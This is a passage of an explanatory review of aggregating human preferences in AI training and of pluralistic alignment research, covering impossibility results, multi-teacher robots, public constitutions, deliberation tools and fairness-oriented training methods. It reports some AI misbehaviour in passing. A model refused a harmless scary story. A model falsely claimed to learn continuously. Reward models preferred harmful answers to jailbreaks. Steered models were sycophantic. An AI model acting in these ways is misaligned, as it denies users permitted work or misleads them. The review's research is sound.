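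These are worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks answers correctly, by average value, if people's differences from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Differences caused by carelessness might meet that condition, but differences over the Pell Grant don't, because the grant matters far more to some students than to others.

### What it takes to recover the average

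A developer who wants a single model for everyone might still want to maximise average value or weight some groups more heavily. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only an affine combination of people's values gives a well-defined goal for training on comparisons. An affine combination multiplies each group's values by a fixed weight and adds the results, possibly with a constant.

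Other rules fail because comparisons show differences in value but not overall levels. For example, a rule that favours whoever is worst off would archive the old mail, which is worth 0.6 to both operators. Adding 10 to all of the second operator's scores doesn't change that operator's choices. But the first operator is now always worse off, so the rule switches to deleting, which the first operator prefers. Averaging still ranks the options the same way, because every option's average rises by 5.

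This result limits what developers can learn from comparisons, but it doesn't show that averaging is fair. Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of weights a social question and suggest that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

The average also depends on how consistently each person chooses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time appears to value it 4.6 points more than the alternative, compared with 1.1 points for someone who picks it 75% of the time. A decisive person can therefore have about four times the influence of a hesitant one, even if the hesitant person has more at stake.

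Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. both prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to recover even the ranking by average value. If developers have two judgements from each person and know which ones belong together, they can estimate how much people's values vary and partly correct for it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for having people compare three answers instead of two.

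An exact method has every group judge every pair of answers, and uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. If three groups value answer A above answer B by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the odds that all three choose A rather than all three choosing B are e^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) to 1. The share of unanimous judgements that favour A therefore determines the total, and dividing by three gives the average.

The method wastes most of the data when people are divided. If each group is equally likely to choose either answer, three groups all agree on 25% of pairs, and ten groups on only 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no method that trains the model directly on these judgements can use the disagreements and still guarantee the best average result across groups. Developers could instead train a reward model for each group and average the scores. This uses all the data, but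 they would have to know who belongs to which group and pay to train and store several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated groups that preferred short, medium and long conversations. Reward models agreed with the true average on 89.6% of pairs when trained on pooled judgements and 93.9% when trained on unanimous ones. When they trained the language model directly, without a separate reward model, using unanimous instead of pooled judgements raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they generated new judgements for each pair until all three groups agreed, so real annotators would have had to do much more work to produce the same amount of data.

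### Scoring answers with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect disagreement when nobody has recorded who made each judgement. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people value the answer very differently.

The test used a dataset that combined two specifications. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair, and others had chosen the less harmful one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model learned only from the helpfulness judgements, and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness judgements. When it learned from both, the figure fell to 53%, correctly indicating that the data lacked some information.

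The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of judgements preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. One trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time. It was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

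Judging answers this way makes the system cautious wherever people disagree. Most operators would want that caution for a jailbreak. But it also brings back the problem with vetoes, since a small group that strongly disliked a harmless answer could stop the model from giving it.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda count. Pooled preference training should therefore keep the robot from hitting the post, because every annotator would prefer both going left and going right to hitting it.

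This guarantee holds only if the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, so changing one score also changes others. Suppose the robot's reward model multiplies a single feature, the robot's position, by a weight. Left is −1, the post is 0 and right is +1. No weight can make the post score below both sides. If most operators prefer going right, the fitted weight will be positive, and hitting the post will score higher than going left, even though every operator would object to that ranking.

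Adding a second feature, the robot's distance from the post, would fix the ranking. Real reward models have far more features, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the problem is not limited to models as simple as the robot's. Halpern and colleagues explain that when a model calculates scores as a weighted sum of features, the usual training methods can reverse a unanimous preference. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the model may get the unanimous one wrong to fit others better. Later work extended the result to more complex models. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

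## What happened when systems were built from pooled specifications?

Theory shows that combining specifications can produce very bad results, but not how often this happens in practice. Researchers have combined several people's demonstrations, written rules, political opinions, and priorities for distributing food and donated hearts. Some of the results were worse than one person's specification alone, and others had the support of most contributors.

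### Robots with several teachers

Training a robot on a second person's demonstrations as well as the first's can make it perform worse. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, trained a policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements, on one skilled operator's demonstrations, then added another set and retrained it. Everyone had the same goal but reached it differently. To put a nut on a peg, for example, one person moved the robot's arm across the table and then down, while another moved it down and then across.

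The table shows how often the robot succeeded in three simulated tasks. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the success rate after the researchers filtered the added demonstrations, as explained below.

| Demonstrations | Square nut on peg | Round nut on peg | Hammer in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set only | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| Plus operator 1 | 54.3%, 61.0% | 26.7%, 32.0% | 38.0%, 39.7% |
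| Plus operator 2 | 40.3%, 42.0% | 22.0%, 26.7% | 33.3%, 32.7% |
| Plus operator 3 | 37.3%, 42.7% | 17.3%, 18.0% | 8.0%, 12.0% |
| Plus operator 4 | 27.3%, 37.3% | 7.3%, 13.3% | 4.0%, 4.0% |

In both nut tasks, operator 1 had supplied the original demonstrations, so adding more in the same style helped. Adding operator 4's demonstrations made the robot worse at all three tasks. In the hammer task, adding just five of them to the original 25 cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4%. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, so differences of a few points may be chance.

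Style may not explain all the damage. In the square nut dataset, operators 3 and 4 were rated as less skilled than operators 1 and 2, and a clumsy demonstration can do harm even if it follows the same plan as a skilled one.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered the demonstrations by scoring how well each new movement fitted the original set. They trained five networks on that set. If the networks' predictions for a situation varied widely, the researchers treated the situation as unfamiliar and gave any new movement a score of 1. Otherwise the score was 1 − min(e/λ, 1), where e is the squared difference between the predicted movement and the new one, and λ is a tolerance. For the square nut, λ was 0.4, so a squared difference of 0.1 scored 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scored 0.

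Removing incompatible movements raised the success rate in 10 of the 12 cases. But with the hammer, the robot still did much worse with filtered demonstrations from operators 3 and 4 than with none from them.

A test on a real robot most resembled the earlier example of the delivery robot and the post. The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forward, and the robot succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then each added five demonstrations in their own style, and the average success rate fell to 30%. One of them tilted the pan sideways, and the retrained robot failed because it moved sideways and forward at once, although either tilt alone could have worked.

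The same four people then tried again with guidance. They watched the original demonstrations first, and a display showed them as they worked whether their movements were compatible. If more than 5% of the movements in a demonstration scored 0 for compatibility, the system rejected it and showed them where they had departed from the original style. With these demonstrations, the robot succeeded 85% of the time. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the unguided version first. In a simulated test that randomly assigned 16 people to one version or the other, the success rate was 15.7% with guidance and 9.6% without.

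Adding operator 4's demonstrations lowered the success rate even of a policy with a separate component for each operator, which should have less need to blend two ways of doing a task. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, the rate fell from 8.0% to 4.7% with the round nut and from 11.3% to 6.7% with the hammer. They explain that a retrained policy can follow the original operator for most of a task but switch to the new operator's movements in a few situations, sometimes with disastrous results. These were small networks trained on a few dozen demonstrations, so larger policies with far more data might do better.

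The guidance worked by getting everyone to copy the first operator, which is harmless when nobody minds which way the pan tilts. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that if the first operator pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, including people who strongly prefer to pour the milk first. The success rates don't capture whether the robot's teachers approved of how it did the task, because they only measure whether it finished.

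### A constitution written by the public

Written rules have to be selected and reworded before they reach a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

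The voters fell into two opinion groups. The researchers looked for statements that both groups liked by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. If 95% and 30% agree, the score is 0.29, even though, with groups of equal size, most people support the statement. This gives each group, however small, something close to a veto, but it doesn't protect a minority too scattered to form its own group.

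Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the document Anthropic used to train its Claude models. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

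The constitution left out statements that divided the groups. One said that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another said that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so the constitution did not settle which should come first. Most statements drew little disagreement. On the median one, the share of participants who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by 75 percentage points. But participants voted on general principles without seeing examples of how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

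Huang and colleagues then trained a public model and a standard model that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Hired raters found the models about equally helpful. They judged the standard model less harmful about 53% of the time, a barely significant difference. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions about controversial subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence showed otherwise, while the standard model declined to take a view.

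Some of the public model's other answers are harder to defend. Its constitution called for responses that were as truthful as possible but also showed "learning from mistakes and improvement", and the researchers left the model to balance such principles. When they asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was constantly learning and got smarter with more data. The standard model answered more accurately that its knowledge did not change after training.

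The rewording may also have changed the meaning of people's statements. Participants wrote statements such as "AI should be respectful", which the researchers turned into "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed a requirement that a model could meet into a quality for it to maximise. One principle was to choose the response that was "least scary", and the public model refused to write a very scary story about death. People who didn't want a menacing chatbot may not have objected to ghost stories. But a single author who wrote "least scary" could have produced the same refusal, so this is only weak evidence against pooling.

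The clearest unintended behaviour came from combining two kinds of training data. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same project, describes early versions of both models that answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, because judgements about harmlessness had outweighed those about helpfulness. The team noticed and reduced the weight on harmlessness, but they might have missed a subtler imbalance.

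The raters who compared the finished models had not written the rules. Huang and colleagues don't report asking the original participants whether they accepted the constitution or the model's behaviour, so we don't know how many of them would have objected to the missing ghost story.

### Statements that nobody in the group wrote

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that people can accept a combined text, because the researchers asked participants in an experiment. They built a system called the Habermas machine, which writes statements for small groups that disagree about political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

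Each member of a group, usually of five people, first writes a private opinion. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Its voting rule prevents very similar statements from splitting the vote, so it avoids the problem that near-copies cause in pooled preference training. The members then rank the statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members also rank.

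To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 six-person groups the mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

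In three sets of experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have favoured it just because it came later, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions took account of the criticisms and others ignored them. People ranked revisions higher when they took account of the criticisms.

At the end of each round, participants said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the group's final statement in two-thirds of cases and what they had originally written in one-third. This is the main evidence that people can endorse a text that none of them wrote.

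The machine's statements gained this support while still giving weight to minority views. The researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to the two sides by comparing its wording with the members' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their views received a weight of 29% in first statements and 36% in revised ones. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority side gained members in 29–32% of rounds and the minority side in 20–26%.

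In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after mediation. Groups became no less divided when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped. Human mediators may have the same effect, since views also converged when the group preferred the human's statement. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

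More than 60% of groups remained divided even after mediation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this result. It rejects the idea that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding, and argues that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who continue to want different things.

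A group statement is also easier to agree on than a specification for an AI system, because it can describe both sides. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully agreeing with it. The shop owner and the solicitor could both sign a statement saying that old mail is a burden to some and a legal record to others, but their assistant would still have to either delete the mail or keep it.

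### Models that vote on their owners' behalf

A system that shares out scarce goods can't avoid such choices. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for deciding which organisation should receive each donation of surplus food. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends food from shops and other donors to places such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had often chosen recipients by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

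The 23 participants included the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. Each answered 40–50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and how recently the recipient had last received food. The researchers used each participant's answers to train a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

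For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by Borda count. Pooled preference training in effect does the same, but here the voters and options are known. The vote can only choose a real recipient, so it can't average conflicting choices into an unworkable one. A staff member then sees the recommendations and how each group of participants' models ranked them, and can make the final decision.

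Lee and colleagues showed participants how the models were combined and interviewed them about the resulting algorithm. According to a summary of *WeBuildAI*, participants were confident that their own models represented their beliefs, and taking part improved the fairness of the procedure. They could still have disagreed with the combined ranking. Only 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions, and the people who ate the food were represented by staff at the recipient organisations instead of taking part themselves.

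### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

A developer can average people's priorities once and design a policy around the result, instead of having each person's model vote on every decision. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 people from academic communities in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Each person answered about 40 questions comparing the overall results of two imaginary transplant systems. In one comparison, the second system would prevent 692 more deaths a year on the waiting list but give 55 fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged areas.

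The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each person gave to six outcomes, with the weights adding up to 1. They averaged the weights across people and trained a policy to perform well under that average. The table compares this policy with the current US policy and with a rule that always chooses the patient expected to gain the most years of life. The researchers ran all three in a simulation that used real records from April to December 2019.

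| Outcome | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life-years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
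| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |

Measured by the averaged weights, the trained policy achieved 95% of the value of an ideal allocation made with perfect knowledge of the future, while the current policy achieved 66%. But the simple rule, which didn't require asking anyone about their priorities, achieved 92%, so most of the improvement over the current policy came from taking expected years of life into account.

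People differed widely around the average. Biologically disadvantaged patients, whose blood type or antibodies can make a match harder to find, received an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Those figures would fit a group in which seven people gave these patients a weight of 0.36, the other 19 gave them zero, and nobody chose a weight near the average.

These differences matter little when comparing the trained policy with the current one, because the trained policy does better on every outcome except distance, which people cared about least. They matter more when choosing between the trained policy and the simple rule. Someone who cared only about years of life would choose the rule, while someone who gave high priority to biologically disadvantaged patients would choose the trained policy.

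Zilberstein and colleagues checked each person's weights against ten further answers, and the weights predicted 76% of them correctly. The main results include no similar check on the average. The researchers could have shown the 26 people the simulated results of all three policies and asked which they would accept.

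## What do pluralistic alignment proposals offer instead of one average?

The heart transplant policy followed an average that may have matched few of the 26 people behind it. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve differing values instead of fitting a single average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it.

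### Three ways to answer one question

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an invented example in which residents ask a chatbot whether their city should expand its car-free streets. In this example, 50% of people want to expand the streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars.

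Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents every reasonable answer, so each resident reads about all three. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could poll people and set a minimum level of support. The chatbot would mention keeping current access if the minimum were 10%, but not if it were 25%. If the developer counts too many answers as reasonable, the chatbot may give weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

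Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot answers from a perspective that someone has chosen. If it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should follow that priority throughout its answer. This risks stereotyping, because people with limited mobility also disagree with each other about streets. Someone also has to decide which perspectives the chatbot may adopt.

Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 residents ask, about 50 hear the case for broad expansion, 30 hear the case for exemptions and 20 hear the case for current access. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but each resident hears only one view, and a harmful view that many people hold would come up often. The developer also has to choose which population to match, since commuters from outside the city might give quite different answers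 from residents.

Ordinary training on human preferences seems to make models worse at matching a population. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from people's survey answers, before and after this training. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance rose in every comparison except one, though all these models are now old.

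The three forms suit a chatbot better than an agent that has to act. If an assistant matched a population split evenly between deleting and keeping old mail, it would delete about half of the solicitor's records. Steering avoids this when each operator has a separate assistant, but when operators share one, somebody still has to choose how to steer it.

### Training for the worst-off group

One way to choose is to look after whichever group does worst. Suppose 80% of residents get around without a car and 20% depend on one, and the two groups value the options as follows:

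| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents without cars (80%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Residents who depend on cars (20%) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average across residents | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Averaging favours broad expansion, which is worth nothing to a fifth of the city. Choosing the option with the highest minimum favours exemptions.

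*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this rule into a training method. The method starts with several reward models and a set of comparisons that records which annotator made each comparison. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the main model, at every step finding the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and adjusting the main model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour.

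The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the figure for the first group in the pair, then the second.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
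|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, ordinary training left the second group worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF improved results for both groups. However, its reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Against that row, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group shrinks to between 2 and 8 percentage points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts.

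A deeper problem is that the method compares scores between groups, but Shirali and colleagues showed that people's choices between answers can't reveal which group is worst off. The number of groups also matters, because if a handful of people with extreme views formed their own group, the model might spend most of its training on them. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models is expensive.

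### Several reward functions that match the vote

A developer can also preserve the disagreement among annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward functions to match how people's preferences are split. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight should score A higher. Distributional preference learning, described earlier, predicts a range of scores for each answer. Here, each reward function ranks all the answers, and a developer can train a separate model on each function.

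The objective is to minimize the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the share of annotators who prefer A and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators and weight them equally, the expected squared error on any pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, the typical gap between p̂ and p would be at most 10 percentage points, so a small panel can be enough.

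Developers can't copy anyone's complete preferences, and finding a perfect panel of reward models is computationally intractable, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one in steps. They train the first model to match the vote shares, then train each new model on the remaining errors. After each addition, they recalculate every model's weight in the panel. The method doesn't require a record of who made each judgement, but several people must have judged each pair.

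On each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the first two to four reward models in that dataset's panel of eight matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function could if it had to give its whole vote to one answer.

That is a low bar when people are closely divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators chose the more popular answer. On a pair with that split, a function that always predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.37², or about 0.14. Two equally weighted functions that always contradict each other would predict 50% and have an error of about 0.02, even if neither used any data on what people want. The result means more for a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%, because at that split the contradictory pair would have a much larger error than the single function.

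A panel can match the population on every pair of answers and still not represent people's views. In one city, half the residents rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and current access last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank exemptions first, broad expansion second and current access last, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair splits 50–50 in both cities, so a panel meant to represent the first city could match it on every pair while holding the second city's views. It might then recommend exemptions half the time, though nobody in the first city ranks them first. Halpern and colleagues point out that avoiding this would require asking people to rank or choose among larger sets of answers.

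The developer may also want to remove extreme reward functions from the panel. Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers can hold only a limited share of a well-matched panel's weight, and that removing them does limited damage to the match. But the proof covers only functions that disagree with people more than twice as often as the best possible function does. In MultiPref, even the best possible function would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about 37% of the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than about 74% of the time. Many functions that a developer might consider extreme would disagree less often than that.

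### Contests and lotteries

The system can draw one reward function from the panel at random, in proportion to the weights, and give the answer that function scores highest. This resembles a random ballot, in which the system picks a person at random and follows their first choice. A view held by a fifth of people then determines the answer about a fifth of the time.

Pairwise contests use randomness differently. The system asks which answer would win a majority vote against each alternative, and draws lots only if no answer beats all the others. Suppose residents rank the options like this:

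| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Expand broadly | Exemptions | Current access |
| 35% | Exemptions | Current access | Expand broadly |
| 25% | Current access | Expand broadly | Exemptions |

Residents prefer broad expansion to exemptions by 65% to 35%, exemptions to current access by 75% to 25%, and current access to broad expansion by 60% to 40%. Whichever option the chatbot recommends, most residents would prefer a particular alternative. The solution is a lottery that no fixed answer can beat on average. It recommends broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 20% and current access 30%. In a vote between the lottery's recommendation and any one option, each side would get half the votes on average. Sorensen and colleagues list such "minimax" solutions among the ways to combine people's judgements.

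The lottery handles near-copies of an answer better than the Borda count does. Ten near-copies would split that answer's chance of being picked, leaving the other answers' chances unchanged.

But the method protects minorities only when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% of residents put broad expansion first, that option beats every alternative and the chatbot always recommends it. The method also ignores how much people care. In the earlier example of summaries of different lengths, it would always choose medium, the length with the lowest average value.

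### Choosing the jury

All these methods take the annotators as given, but jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the operator choose whose judgements count. A developer trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new answer. The operator then selects a jury, and the system combines the jurors' predicted judgements.

With the values in the first table, a jury of ten that mirrors the city would have eight residents without cars and two who depend on cars. Broad expansion wins with an average of 0.80. If the operator instead seats five of each, and no resident changes their mind, broad expansion falls to 0.50 and exemptions win with 0.75.

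Sorensen and colleagues suggest a formula that lets the operator decide how much inequality between jurors to accept:

w = (the average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is the value of an answer to each juror. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. As α grows, the jurors who value the answer least count for more, until only the worst-off juror matters, as in MaxMin-RLHF. When α is 1, w is defined separately as the nth root of the product of the n values, so one juror can veto an answer by giving it 0.

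An operator might have good reason to choose an unrepresentative jury. For example, an online community deciding which posts to remove could give extra seats to the members who face the most harassment. But predicting each juror's judgments takes a lot of data. Grouping jurors by nationality or another characteristic takes less, but it treats people in a group as more alike than they are. The predictions could also be wrong about the people the operator wanted to include, so Sorensen and colleagues recommend checking the results with real people.

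### What current evaluations can show

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related subjects, published up to 14 October 2026. Only 29 both pursued one of the three forms and tested it against the views of an identifiable population. Some pursued more than one form or studied several kinds of population, which gave 38 entries: 18 on distributional pluralism, 16 on steerable pluralism and 4 on Overton pluralism. None of the Overton work tested whether a model covered the views within a particular country or social group. The review was not exhaustive, and only one person classified each work.

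Researchers have built several systems for presenting a range of views. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method, collects contributions from models that represent different communities and has another model combine them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. Either system could look more pluralistic just by adding views, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both the share of people's views that a model includes and the share of its stated views that people actually hold. If residents hold three positions and the chatbot lists four, but only two match, it scores 67% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

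A test of steering has to show that the model moved towards the group's real opinions, not just that its answer changed. Even a correct answer may not show whose policy a model is applying. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's policy when they make decisions for it. In one area of work, some models followed the intended decision process much more closely than others, but their results were similarly accurate, so a firm that checked only the results could not detect the difference.

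A match with a whole population can be just as misleading. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a proposal. A model that swapped the groups' views would still correctly predict 50% support overall. Similarly, if people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, only a tenth of its answers are misplaced, but it never gives the smallest group's answer.

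### Should a model represent every preference?

Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to the aim of pluralistic alignment itself. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue that many widely held preferences do harm and that AI should not reproduce them. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment, and a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. A model that adapted to local practice might help its users do the same and so help sustain the practice.

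Kazeev and Phan would replace preferences with a minimum standard that every system must meet. The system would aim for competence, meaning that its advice works, within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No result, however persuasive, would justify an exception, although the system could always refuse a request. Beyond that standard, they accept pluralism. This would probably apply to car-free streets, since no fact settles how to weigh clean air against easy parking. The chatbot could present all three options, but it couldn't invent accident figures to support one of them.

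Supporters of pluralism can reply that their proposals already set limits. Sorensen and colleagues exclude unreasonable answers from the Overton window and allow developers to forbid steering models towards hateful views. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this, but want developers to put the limits first and state them openly.

Another reply is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but argue that each part can be tested by something other than popularity. For instance, accuracy can be checked against facts, and competence against results.

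This answer is convincing for accuracy but weaker for some of their own examples. They note that physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness constraint would not exclude it there. Competence might exclude it, because there is evidence that physical punishment harms children, but only once someone has decided which results count, and they accept that people can legitimately disagree about that. They also accept some flexibility on honesty, so a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial. Two developers could adopt the same floor and still draw that line in different places.

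### Does steering make a model flatter a group?

Another objection is that a model trained on a group's opinions may learn to tell people what they want to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested for such side effects by steering four small open models towards 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The most effective of its three methods trained each model to prefer the group's most common survey answers over others.

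On new questions, the models' preferred answers matched the target group's most common ones about 40% of the time before this training and 47% afterwards. Some groups gained more than others, even though groups within each category had equal amounts of training data. The match rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans, and from 39% to 48% for women and from 41% to 44% for men.

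The researchers then gave the models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each case. On a five-point scale of how strongly replies affirmed the poster, models steered towards Democrats averaged 2.93 and those steered towards Republicans averaged 2.66. But when a user challenged their factual answers, the models steered towards Democrats replaced a correct answer with a wrong one less often, on 10% of questions compared with 13% for those steered towards Republicans.

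The Democrat models were warmer to everyone, because neither the posts nor the questions identified the user's group. These results therefore don't show that a model flatters the group it was steered towards. A version without extra training comes closer to testing flattery, because the model received a one-line description of the user. Replies to the same posts scored 2.97 for affirmation when the description was of a woman and 2.76 when it was of a man.

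Some of the changes may reflect opinions more than flattery. In one post, a father refused to let his daughter join an astronomy club. A Democrat model's reply called him a concerned parent but questioned his decision, while the Republican version's reply supported the decision in cooler terms. It is hard to say which reply is more flattering.

Three of the study's seven measures of sycophancy varied between groups by more than chance would explain. Because some measures rose while others fell, a single average hid about half of the change. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the benefits and side effects for each group separately. They trained each model only once, so some differences between groups could come from chance in training.

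### Who sets the limits?

The people affected by an AI system could negotiate its rules, so that neither a developer nor a majority sets them alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed this in 2025, arguing that AI systems should follow norms agreed on by everyone with a stake instead of trying to match preferences. Kazeev and Phan reply that if the negotiators hold harmful values, the process may simply legitimize them. A committee that writes a floor could have the same problem, and negotiators at least have to give reasons to people who disagree with them. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities challenge it.

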